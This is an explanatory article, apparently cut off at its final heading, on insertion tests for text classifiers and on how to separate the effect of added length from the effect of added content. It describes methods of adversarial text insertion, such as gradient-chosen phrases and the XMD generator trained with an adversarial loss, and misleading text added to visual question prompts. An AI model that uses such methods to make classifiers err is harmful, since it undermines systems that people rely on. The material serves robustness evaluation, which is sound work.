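# Separating length from content when testing classifiers with inserted text

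## What an insertion test measures, and why length is a confound

An insertion test measures how well a text classifier performs when words are added to its input. A researcher takes a set of texts with known correct labels, records how well the classifier labels them, adds some words to each text and runs the classifier again. If the added words don't change the correct label, any drop in performance is treated as a failure of the classifier. But adding words also makes a text longer, and length alone can affect a classifier's performance. A lower score could therefore be due to the meaning of the added words or simply to their number.

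### Classifiers, tokens and scores

A text classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that assigns a text to one of a fixed list of categories, or labels. Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn to match texts to labels from a large set of labelled examples. Before the network processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A short common word is usually one token, while a web link, which a reader sees as a single item, can become a dozen. Two insertions with the same word count may therefore have different numbers of tokens.

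Suppose a relief organisation sorts social media posts into "damage report" and "other", and this post arrives:

> The bridge on Mill Road collapsed this morning.

The classifier labels it a damage report, correctly. Here is the same post with a sentence added:

> The bridge on Mill Road collapsed this morning. My cousin took this photo from the hill, and the sky behind it looked lovely.

The bridge is still down, so the correct label is still "damage report". If the classifier now outputs "other", the insertion has caused an error. We can't tell from one example whether this happened because "sky" and "lovely" are typical of posts that report no damage, or because the eight words about the bridge now make up only a third of the post.

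Researchers summarise many such cases in a score. Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. It flatters a classifier when one label dominates. Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, worked with disaster posts of which 53% belonged to the class "not humanitarian", so a program that gave every post that label would be right about half the time while telling nothing apart. (Dilution is their word for adding related text that weakens the effect of the original information.)

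F1 guards against this. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's "damage report" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true damage reports that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. With more than two labels, researchers often average the F1 scores for each label and call the result macro-F1. On the unaltered disaster posts, the main classifier of Verma and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.828 and an F1 of 0.734. Accuracy is an adequate measure when the labels are roughly balanced. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) chose it as their main measure for that reason in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*.

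### The invariance assumption

An insertion test relies on the assumption that the added words do not change the correct label, so a robust classifier should keep its answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) generalized this check in *Beyond Accuracy* as the invariance test, in which the tester makes a change that preserves the label and expects the same prediction as before. In one test, they added randomly generated web links and user names to tweets about airlines, which should not affect the opinion a tweet expresses. Five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial services, failed on 7.4% to 24.8% of the cases.

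Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had earlier argued from logic that the label should not change. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Joining a sentence to a statement that is always true doesn't change whether the sentence is true, so they appended "and true is true" and kept the original label.

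More recent studies may leave the wording to a language model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) includes instructions to work a random sentence into a text "without affecting the main ideas". This condition is the invariance assumption written as an instruction, and each study has to check whether the original labels still hold after the insertion.

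Unlike a random link, an adversarial insertion is inserted text that someone has chosen or generated to make the classifier err while the correct label stays the same.

Adversarial insertions against neural text classifiers date from 2017. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) attacked, among others, a network that sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes such as Company, Building and Film. They used the network's gradients (the rates at which its error changes as the input changes) to find the phrases that pushed it most strongly towards each class, then inserted phrases from the class they wanted. Adding the single word "historic" to a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the network's label from Company, with 99.7% confidence, to Building, with 88.6% confidence. For other texts they put several such phrases into a whole sentence.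 The label of an entry on a light aircraft changed to Film after they added a made-up 12-word sentence about its appearance in an American romantic movie. In a test, 23 students classified the altered texts about as well as the originals, at 94.8% against 94.2%. In the same year Robin Jia and Percy Liang got reading-comprehension systems to give wrong answers by appending distracting sentences to the paragraphs the systems use to answer questions.

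Adding the word "historic" to an encyclopaedia paragraph barely lengthens it, so the word's meaning is the only plausible cause of the result. Meaning is also the likely cause in the other encyclopaedia case, where a 12-word sentence was added, given how the attackers chose the words. But a fair test would compare that sentence with another 12-word sentence that has no film vocabulary.

Liang and colleagues did control for length elsewhere in the same work. When they had no access to the network's gradients, they tested which words mattered by replacing one word at a time with the same number of spaces as it had characters and measuring the change in confidence. They didn't delete the word because that would also have shifted the rest of the text, and some classifiers are sensitive to such shifts.

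### What the total drop contains

Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Let x be the original text, d the inserted text and L(d) the length of the inserted text, in words or tokens. Let x + d be the text with the insertion in place, wherever in x it goes. Over a set of test texts,

total drop = performance on x − performance on x + d

The drop is measured in points of whichever score the study uses. Some papers instead report it as a share of the starting score, which makes it look larger. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a drop of 0.20 points, or 25% of the starting score.

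The total drop combines the effects of several simultaneous changes. Inserting text adds both words and meaning. It may also move the original words, since an insertion at the front pushes all of them back and one in the middle separates neighbours. The added text may be odd in itself, especially if it repeats a phrase.

The experiments of Naik and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the effects of length and content afterwards. In one test they added the four words "and true is true" once, at the end of the hypothesis. In another, which they meant as a test of length, they added the phrase five times, at the end of the premise. On sentences from the same genres as the training data, the system with the best original accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% with the single copy and to 48.2% with the five copies. Of the six systems, three lost more accuracy with the single copy and three lost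 more with the five copies. These results don't establish that length makes no difference, because the longer insertion also sat in a different sentence and repeated itself.

A third test from the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. The appended phrase was "and false is not true", which is one word longer than the single "and true is true" and was put in the same place. All six systems scored 3 to 10 points lower with it than with "and true is true". Because the two phrases barely differ in length or position, the wording is the most likely cause of the extra loss. This fits an earlier finding by Naik and colleagues, who looked through one system's mistakes and saw that words such as "not" made it more likely to answer "contradiction".

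### Confounds and matched lengths

A confound is a second factor that changes together with the one under study and could produce the same result. When a researcher tests whether the meaning of inserted text misleads a classifier, length is a confound because every insertion also makes the text longer.

The standard remedy is a matched-length control, a comparison in which the insertions have the same number of words or tokens. Take a filler text n that is as long as d, so that L(n) = L(d), but gives no evidence for any label. The total drop then splits in two:

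total drop = (performance on x − performance on x + n) + (performance on x + n − performance on x + d)

The first bracket is the length effect, measured with the filler n. The second is the content effect, the difference between two insertions of equal length but different content. The equation always holds because the middle term cancels, but how well it separates length from content depends on the filler. If n happens to suggest a label or reads strangely, the first bracket also includes that effect, and a different filler would give a different split.

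In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, a task close to classification. They kept only the 920 questions that every model answered correctly without added text, so accuracy started at 100%. They then added text arguing for a wrong answer or, as a control, neutral text of similar length.

| Model | Accuracy with neutral text | Accuracy with misleading text | Total drop | Length effect | Content effect |
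|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL-2.5-7B | 97.8% | 64.4% | 35.6 points | 2.2 points | 33.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 69.9% | 30.1 points | 0.8 points | 29.3 points |

In this experiment, the content of the text caused nearly all the harm. The misleading condition alone could not have shown this, because a drop of 35.6 points could have come from the added length, the content, or both. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) makes the same point about studies of how worked examples in a prompt affect a language model: without random text or another control of matched length, researchers cannot separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of the examples' content.

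### Insertion compared with substitution

The problem is mostly specific to insertion. The other common way to attack a classifier is to replace some words with synonyms or other plausible substitutes, which keeps the text about the same length. Papers on word-level attacks often report the share of words changed, as *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) does.

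Substituting words can make a classifier fail without lengthening the text. Leite and colleagues replaced about 10% of the eligible words in short factual claims with synonyms. On one of their two datasets, this lowered the macro-F1 of a fact-checking classifier given the correct evidence from 0.943 to 0.844. Their own attack uses a language model to rewrite claims in persuasive language, which could easily have made the claims longer. They identified this as a possible confound and told the model to stay within 20% of the original length. The rewritten claims were on average 1.44 tokens longer than the originals, which averaged 17.47 tokens.

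Substitution also has a drawback, because it removes part of the original text. Insertion keeps every original word in order, so it is easier to argue that the evidence for the right label is still there. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) ran both kinds of attack on the same classifiers, using a language model to propose the new words. Insertion lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language network, more than replacement did on all seven datasets. On Amazon reviews, for instance, accuracy fell from 96% to 36% with replacements and to 20% with insertions.

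That gap cannot be put down to length alone, because the two attacks differed in other ways. Only a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the target word, and an insertion could go on either side of that word, which gave the attacker two places to try. For two older kinds of network, insertion was ahead on some datasets and replacement on others. Comparing insertion with replacement is therefore a poor way to measure a length effect, and it is better to compare two insertions of equal length.

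### Why the difference matters in practice

The right way to repair a classifier that fails an insertion test depends on why it failed. If the classifier does badly on long texts regardless of their content, the developer might train it on longer examples, or split each text into passages and classify them separately. If particular kinds of wording cause the errors, it makes more sense to train the classifier on more examples of that wording, or to filter the wording out.

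*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) reports a repair that worked on one problem but had little effect on the other. It tested Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one option from a list. When the text contained a newly worded sentence pushing for the attacker's option, a version of Laya with some earlier training against manipulation still chose that option in 36.3% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. After further training on several hundred examples of such sentences, it did so in 3.1%.

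They also padded the texts with boilerplate that favoured no option. Before the further training, the model lost 15.9% of its correct answers with one set of boilerplate and 22.0% with another. Afterwards, it still lost 13.2% and 20.0%. A developer who looked only at the manipulative sentences would have missed these remaining losses and considered the model repaired.

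## How added words alone can change a prediction

Inserted text can change a classifier's output even if the text contains no evidence for any label. How this happens depends on how the network combines tokens, how many tokens it accepts, and how long its training texts were. Several mechanisms can act at once, and not all of them lower the score.

### Averaging

The simplest neural classifiers score each token and average the scores. Suppose positive scores count towards "damage report" and a post has 12 tokens that score 0.5 each, so the mean is 0.5. Now insert 20 tokens that score exactly 0:

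(12 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 32 = 0.1875

The mean has fallen to about 0.19, although all the original words are still there and the new ones give no evidence against the label.

Whether the label changes depends on the threshold. If the classifier outputs "damage report" for any mean above 0, the label stays the same but with less confidence. If the threshold is 0.25, as might happen when damage reports are rare in the training data, the label changes.

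If a network adds the scores instead of averaging them, inserting words that score 0 leaves the total at 6. Real words seldom score exactly 0, though, and 20 words at −0.1 each would lower the sum by 2. If a network keeps only the highest score, the insertion has no effect unless a new word scores higher than every original word. The type of filler also matters when scores are averaged, since padding made of copies of the original post would leave the mean at 0.5.

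### Attention

Most current text classifiers are transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. Instead of weighting all tokens equally, a transformer uses many small units called attention heads. Each head gives every token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into weights:

weight of token i = e^(logit of i) / sum of e^(logit of j) over all tokens j

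The weights always add up to 1, so each new token takes some weight away from the others. Say the word "collapsed" has a logit 3 higher than every other token in the post. Among n tokens its weight is

e³ / (e³ + n − 1)

This is 20.1/31.1 = 0.65 for 12 tokens and 20.1/51.1 = 0.39 for 32.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that adding tokens must eventually dilute attention if the gap between the highest and lowest logit never exceeds some value δ. At the usual softmax setting, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n, where n is the number of tokens, and this limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. The average across its attention heads was 5.69, which caps the weight of any one token at about 0.07. Dilution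 doesn't constrain every head at that length, however, because the head with the widest gap had a δ of 14.78, for which the formula sets no limit.

A trained model can offset this loss of weight by giving the important token a larger logit advantage in longer texts. To keep the weight of "collapsed" at 0.65 among 32 tokens, its advantage has to rise from 3 to about 4.04. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the general rule that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

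To test whether a network would learn to scale its attention logits with context size, Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, gave a small language model a separate adjustable multiplier on those logits for each size up to 1,024 tokens. After training, the multipliers closely followed the logarithm of the context size. Standard softmax has no such multiplier, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single one for all heads would not be enough, because different heads need different scaling.

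A model can also correct for the lower weight afterwards. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not affect a layer's output. A head outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token. If the model has learned to map filler tokens to zero vectors, the output in the example is 0.39 times the vector for "collapsed" instead of 0.65 times. This output is smaller but points in the same direction, and a normalisation step directly after the head would restore its size. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) proposes adding such a step for this purpose. The correction only works if the model treats the inserted words as filler.

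The attention formula also shows why length and content are hard to separate. Inserting one token with the same logit as "collapsed" reduces the weight of "collapsed" to 20.1/(31.1 + 20.1) = 0.39, the same as inserting 20 neutral tokens.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced such shifts of attention inside five open language models. In their running example, they prepended short texts to the prompt "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. The longest of the three texts, a sentence naming the capital of France, raised it by 1.8.

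Kukreja and colleagues then identified a small set of attention heads that shifted attention from the question to the irrelevant text. These heads supported the correct answer less, mainly because they drew less from the question. When the researchers stopped about ten heads per model from attending to the irrelevant text, the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks. So a short insertion can take attention from the original text, but the amount and any harm depend on the insertion's topic.

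### The input limit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and software usually drops the rest. If a researcher inserts 60 tokens at the front of a 500-token news article, the classifier doesn't receive the last 48 tokens of the article. If the researcher puts the same 60 tokens at the end, the classifier receives the whole article and only the first 12 tokens of the insertion.

If an article already fills the classifier's input limit, text inserted at the end is cut off and has no effect, so the classifier looks robust. Text inserted at the front pushes the end of the article past the limit. A researcher could count the resulting error as a failure because the evidence for the right label is still in the full text, but that evidence may have been cut off.

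Testers can avoid truncation by choosing texts short enough that the added words still fit within the model's input limit. To test whether added sentences would make a BERT-based classifier label fake news articles as real, Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, picked articles of fewer than 200 tokens so that the longer versions would stay within the 512-token limit. Short posts rarely reach that limit, and many newer language models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens.

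### Length cues

A classifier can also learn to use length as evidence if texts with different labels tend to differ in length in its training data. In the training set of the fake-news dataset that Pal and Tople used, 72% of the real articles filled BERT's 512 tokens, compared with 45% of the fake ones. If the set had equal numbers of each, a program that called articles real if they filled the 512 tokens and fake if they were shorter would be right (72 + 55)/2 = 63.5% of the time.

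Pal and Tople's classifier had an accuracy of 92.1%. They took 100 real and 100 fake articles and removed more and more sentences from them. Accuracy on the real articles fell from about 90% to 12%, while accuracy on the fake ones rose to 100%. The classifier was labeling shortened articles as fake almost regardless of their content.

Deleting sentences removes evidence as well as length, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length. If the lost evidence had left the classifier guessing, its accuracy on the fake articles should have fallen too, so the length cue is a good explanation. But the classifier might instead label articles "fake" by default unless they contain enough signs of real reporting, and a short text contains fewer of those. Padding the shortened articles to their original length with neutral text would help separate the two explanations.

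Pal and Tople added sentences from a real article to short fake articles, and accuracy on the fake ones fell from 100% to 61%. They argue that the added sentences moved BERT's internal representation of the text towards that of the real article. But their earlier result implies that making a fake article longer should push the prediction towards "real" whatever the added sentences are about, so length may explain some of the drop. They could have controlled for this by adding sentences of the same total length from another fake article.

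### Lengths that are rare in training

Length can affect a prediction even when it is unrelated to the labels, because the classifier may have been trained on few texts as long as the altered one. Suppose the lengths of 10,000 training posts follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 tokens and a standard deviation of 5. Adding 20 tokens to a post of average length brings it to 40, four standard deviations above the mean. The expected number of training posts at least that long is 0.3. Real collections have more long texts than a bell curve implies, but the classifier would still have had few training examples of that length.

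Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than those seen in training. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head concentrated its weight on the right item, but as they kept doubling the size, the weight spread to the other items. Large models have related problems. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on reproducing sequences of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, and every model's accuracy fell as the sequences got longer. Copying requires every symbol to be right, so a classifier, which outputs one label, will not necessarily lose as much accuracy.

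### The stress tests of 2018

Naik and colleagues made an early attempt to isolate a length effect by appending statements that are always true. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of all six systems on sentences from the same genres as the training data. Random guessing gives 33%.

| System | How it combines words | No added text | Word-overlap test: "and true is true", once, on the hypothesis | Negation test: "and false is not true", once, on the hypothesis | Length-mismatch test: "and true is true", five times, on the premise |
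|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | stacked recurrent layers | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Chen et al. | recurrent layers with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| RiverCorners | average, with attention | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | maximum | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| BiLSTM baseline | average | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| CBOW baseline | sum | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

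The length-mismatch test adds 20 words and the word-overlap test adds four, but no two of the tests differ in length alone.

In the table, the two systems that average over word positions, and the one that adds up word vectors, lost 5 to 7 points more with the 20 words than with the four. InferSent, which keeps the maximum, scored almost 9 points higher with the 20 words. This roughly fits how averaging works, since extra copies of a phrase keep shifting an average but add little to a maximum. Six systems are too few to confirm this explanation, and the difference in position could also have contributed.

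Naik and colleagues offered an explanation based on content. The systems had learned that a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise probably follows from it. Adding words to only one of the two sentences reduces this overlap, so the systems tend to answer "neutral", meaning that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. The errors support this explanation. For the system of Chen et al., wrong answers of "neutral" made up 33% of errors on the original sentences, 85% on the word-overlap test and 66% on the length-mismatch test.

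The negation test gave a similar result. Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" to cause more wrong answers of "contradiction", but they found no increase. They found more wrong answers of "neutral" instead, which they attributed to the other added words.

A retraining experiment provides a better comparison. Naik and colleagues retrained the BiLSTM baseline on examples that contained the negation phrase "false is not true". It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, close to its original accuracy, but only 49.0% when the phrase was replaced with "green is not red". Both phrases have four words, so length can't explain the 20-point difference. The retrained system had learned to ignore one particular phrase.

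People can check whether the altered sentences remain fair. Annotators agreed with the original label for 91% of the word-overlap examples and 85% of the length-mismatch ones. These rates are similar to the agreement reported for the dataset itself, but the fivefold repetition may still have made the sentences slightly harder for humans as well.

### Measurements on recent language models

Newer studies insert far longer text, often into multiple-choice questions, which resemble classification because the model picks from a fixed list. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question in each problem. They first checked that the models could still find the evidence. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, recited the evidence and question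 word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its accuracy on those problems still dropped by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues then tried to remove the content from the added text by replacing the essays with blank spaces. Llama and a second open model, Mistral-7B, did better than with the essays but still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. Finally, the researchers masked the added tokens so that the models could not attend to them, while keeping the same distance between the question and the evidence. On MMLU, Llama fell from 62.8% to 41.7% and Mistral from 53.8% to 42.0%. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so dilution of the kind calculated above cannot have caused these drops.

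Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion from the masking experiment that length alone does harm. Training doesn't include long stretches of masked positions, so they may cause trouble that ordinary filler does not.

To test this, Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for the code. Accuracy varied widely even at a fixed length. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, the model was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy was 48% to 54%. With statements in the same format as the evidence, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

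Attention predicted these failures much better than length did. Over 126,473 trials on five models, the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss (the drop in the log-probability of the correct code), while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until that share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If the earlier toy example behaved like this model, the fall from 0.65 to 0.39 would barely raise the loss, but a slightly longer insertion could raise it a lot.

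Retrieving a code is easier than reasoning about a question, however, and on MMLU Liu did find losses from visible filler. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with nothing added. At 4,096 tokens it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with visible blank space. For the same model, exam and length, the measured length effect is 1.6 points with neutral text and 23.1 points with blank space. Blank space caused the largest loss, even though it seems an obvious choice for a filler without content.

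Larger commercial models were mostly steadier in Du and colleagues' tests. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, while Gemini's score on school mathematics problems rose by 6.2. The exception was a Claude model, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. All of these models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, whose losses may differ in size.

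Two other studies used padding to test whether length explained a drop in performance. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items in one prompt. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item made little difference, so length alone was unlikely to explain why models did worse with more items. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions about Korean spelling with four kinds of text. Length did not generally hurt performance there either, but one model, HyperCLOVA X Think, did much worse when the padding was in English.

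A much smaller addition can have a large effect if it changes how the answer options compare. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o lengthen the options of MMLU questions without giving hints about the answer. They checked 100 rewritten examples by hand and found that the meaning had changed in only one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer | All wrong options longer |
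|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 93.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 85.6 |

The models favoured an option that was longer than the rest, as they might if they had learned a length cue. The added length did not simply make the questions harder, since accuracy didn't fall in every column. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5 1.5B, rose from 60.3% to 89.0% or fell to 36.3%, depending on which option Zhao and colleagues lengthened. The preference grew with the amount of text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% when the right option had under 10 words, 75.3% when it had 10 to 20, and 84.0% when it had over 20. But a preference for long answers alone doesn't explain the last column, where all the wrong options were lengthened. Llama 3.1 70B did better there than on the original questions, perhaps because the short option stood out.

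Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, give a different kind of evidence. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) took English texts and their translations, then copied each English text and changed the meaning of one sentence in the copy. A model passes if its numbers for the translation are closer to those for the original than to those for the altered copy. On one collection, performance was on average 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. On another, it was 16.0% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences.

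Dilution could explain this result, since the changed sentence is a smaller part of a longer text. But Michail and colleagues compared different texts of different lengths instead of padding the same ones, so their result shows only an association with length. The longer texts may also have differed in subject or style, and they gave the editing software more sentences to choose from.

### When longer text makes a prediction more stable

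A classifier's label can also be harder to change when the text is longer. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed a method that can prove, for a given text, that changing, inserting or deleting any one character will not alter the label. The texts for which the proof succeeded were longer on average than the others, at 259 characters against 228 for news items and 127 against 98 for film-review sentences. The same pattern appeared when they tried every one-character edit, so their method of proof does not explain it.

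The classifier adds up contributions from every position in the text, and it was trained so that one edit could change the winning label's lead by at most 1. Suppose each character adds 0.008 to that lead. A text of 100 characters then has a lead of 0.8, which one edit might overturn, while a text of 250 characters has a lead of 2.0, which is too large for any single edit to overturn.

The benefit comes from more evidence for the right label, which a long original text often has and neutral filler does not. If someone padded the 100-character text with 150 neutral characters, its lead would still be 0.8 and one edit might still overturn it.

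## The 2022 study that matched insertions by repetition and truncation

The practice of matching insertions by repeating short ones and cutting long ones comes from an appendix to *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*. Naik and colleagues had already repeated a phrase to make a text longer, but not to bring different insertions to the same length. Verma and colleagues had good reason to match lengths because they compared a dozen kinds of inserted text, with average lengths from under 3 words to over 39. The text from their own generator was among the longest and did the most damage, so its length alone could have explained the result.

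### A classifier for text and images

Verma and colleagues built a multimodal classifier, which labels a social media post from its text and image together. They first trained two classifiers separately, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for the text and VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, for the images. They then joined the outputs of the two networks' second-to-last layers into one list of 1,024 numbers, a step called fusion, and trained a small network to predict the label from that list.

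Inserted text changes only the text part of the input, so the harm it can do depends on how much the fused classifier relies on text. On posts about disasters, the classifier relied heavily on text. The text classifier alone had an F1 of 0.713, the image classifier alone 0.429, and the fused classifier 0.734.

Ofli, Alam and Imran (2020), in *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response*, also built an image-only classifier on VGG-16. Its accuracy on the same test posts was 76.8%, compared with 52.8% for the 2022 study's image-only classifier, in which only the last three layers were new. A fused classifier with a stronger image half might lose less accuracy when someone adds text.

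The disaster posts come from CrisisMMD, a collection of English-language Twitter posts about seven natural disasters of 2017. Ofli and colleagues prepared the standard version, which has 7,216 posts. Of the 955 test posts, 504 are "not humanitarian", 235 "other relevant information", 126 "rescue, volunteering or donation effort", 81 "infrastructure and utility damage" and 9 "affected individuals". Annotators had labelled each post's text and image separately, and Ofli and colleagues kept only the posts whose two labels agreed. This agreement supports the invariance assumption, because an accurate description of the image should point to the same label as the original text.

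The F1 scores of Verma and colleagues are almost certainly macro-F1, which weights every label equally. Weighting each label by its number of posts would make average recall equal accuracy, but average recall is 0.725 and accuracy is 0.828. The nine posts about affected individuals therefore count for a fifth of the score.

The other dataset consists of Reddit posts with four emotional labels (creepy, rage, gore and happy), and its test set has 318 posts. Even before any words were inserted, the fused classifier, which combines the image with the text, had an F1 of 0.793, well below the 0.941 of the image classifier alone.

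### The inserted texts

Verma and colleagues illustrate their insertions with a post that reads "seen from above. entire california communities reduced to ash." The correct label is "infrastructure and utility damage".

Some insertions follow a simple rule. One is a random web link, as in the airline test of Ribeiro and colleagues. Others are keywords taken from the image ("earth rock"), from the text ("california communities reduced") or from both. The longest rule-based insertion is the text of the other test post with the most similar image. That post may have a different label, so its text can contain real evidence for a wrong answer.

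Language models wrote the remaining insertions. Two versions of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, continued the post. One was the original model, and the other had been trained further on posts from the same dataset. Two image-captioning models, SCST and XLAN, described the picture. For the example post, one caption was "broken rocks lying on the ground".

The last kind of insertion comes from XMD, the generator that Verma and colleagues built to write text that fits both the post and its image while making the classifier err. It works in three steps:

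1. A keyword extractor picks up to five words from the post.
2. An object detector looks for 150 common kinds of object in the image and keeps the names of those that fill at least 10% of it.
3. A language model writes new text around both sets of keywords, and XMD appends the result to the post.

The last step uses the language model from *POINTER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to write text that must contain given words. The model starts with only those words and inserts others between them in successive rounds. It stops when it predicts that no gap needs another word.

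### Training the generator to cause errors

POINTER had already learned from Wikipedia text. Verma and colleagues trained it further in two stages. For five passes through the training posts, it learned to rebuild each post from the post's own keywords. The generation loss, L_gen, measures how badly it does this. For one more pass, they added an adversarial loss:

L_combined = L_gen + λ L_adv, with λ = 0.01

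L_adv = −(y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ))

Here ŷ is the total probability that the classifier gives to the wrong labels, and y is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the answer is wrong and ŷ is 0.6, the adversarial loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. Words that raise ŷ to 0.9 lower the loss to 0.11, so training makes the generator more likely to write them. Because λ is small, most of the weight stays on writing plausible posts.

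As printed, the formula has the opposite effect on posts that the classifier still labels correctly, because y is 0 for those posts and the loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain of the right answer. Setting y to 1 for every post would give the behaviour that Verma and colleagues describe, so the printed definition may contain an error. In their tests, the adversarial loss did lower the classifier's F1, and raising λ lowered it further, although the inserted text also became less relevant to the post.

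For the California post, XMD generated a 21-word question about why whole communities had been destroyed or "reduced to a few bare earth bare rock formation". The classifier's label then changed from infrastructure damage to "not humanitarian". This is clearly an error, because the new words mention devastation and destruction, which support the original label.

### Matching the lengths

The original disaster posts average 12 words. XMD added an average of 38 words, about three times the length of the post, while the keyword insertions added only 3 to 6. To compare the methods fairly, Verma and colleagues aimed for about 20 inserted words each. They repeated the keywords, links and captions between two and eight times and truncated XMD's text. They left both GPT-2 versions unchanged because these were already close to the target.

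The table combines the F1 scores from their main experiments with those from the length appendix. The last column is the difference from 0.734, the score on the original posts.

| Inserted text | Average words added | Adjustment | F1 before matching | F1 after matching | Drop after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web link | not given | repeated 5 times | 0.705 | 0.693 | 0.041 |
| Image keywords | 3.2 | repeated 5 times | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.023 |
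| Text keywords | 2.8 | repeated 8 times | 0.736 | 0.726 | 0.008 |
| Text and image keywords | 5.9 | repeated 4 times | 0.706 | 0.681 | 0.053 |
| Text of the post with the most similar image | 11.7 | repeated twice | 0.642 | not given | not given |
| SCST caption | 9.1 | repeated twice | 0.666 | 0.657 | 0.077 |
| XLAN caption | 8.6 | repeated twice | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.072 |
| GPT-2 | 20.9 | none | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.050 |
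| GPT-2, further trained | 22.9 | none | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.106 |
| XMD, image keywords only, no adversarial loss | 36.4 | truncated | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.085 |
| XMD, image keywords only, adversarial loss | 39.5 | truncated | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.102 |
| XMD, full version | 38.0 | truncated | 0.564 | 0.571 | 0.163 |

Some percentages in the paper's prose don't match its tables, so it is safer to calculate the drops from the scores. The prose gives a drop of 9.6% for GPT-2, but a fall from 0.734 to 0.684 is 6.8%. For the further-trained GPT-2, it gives 15.1%, but the drop calculated from the scores is 14.4%. The headline figure for XMD, 23.3%, is close to the calculated 23.2%.

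### Reading the matched scores

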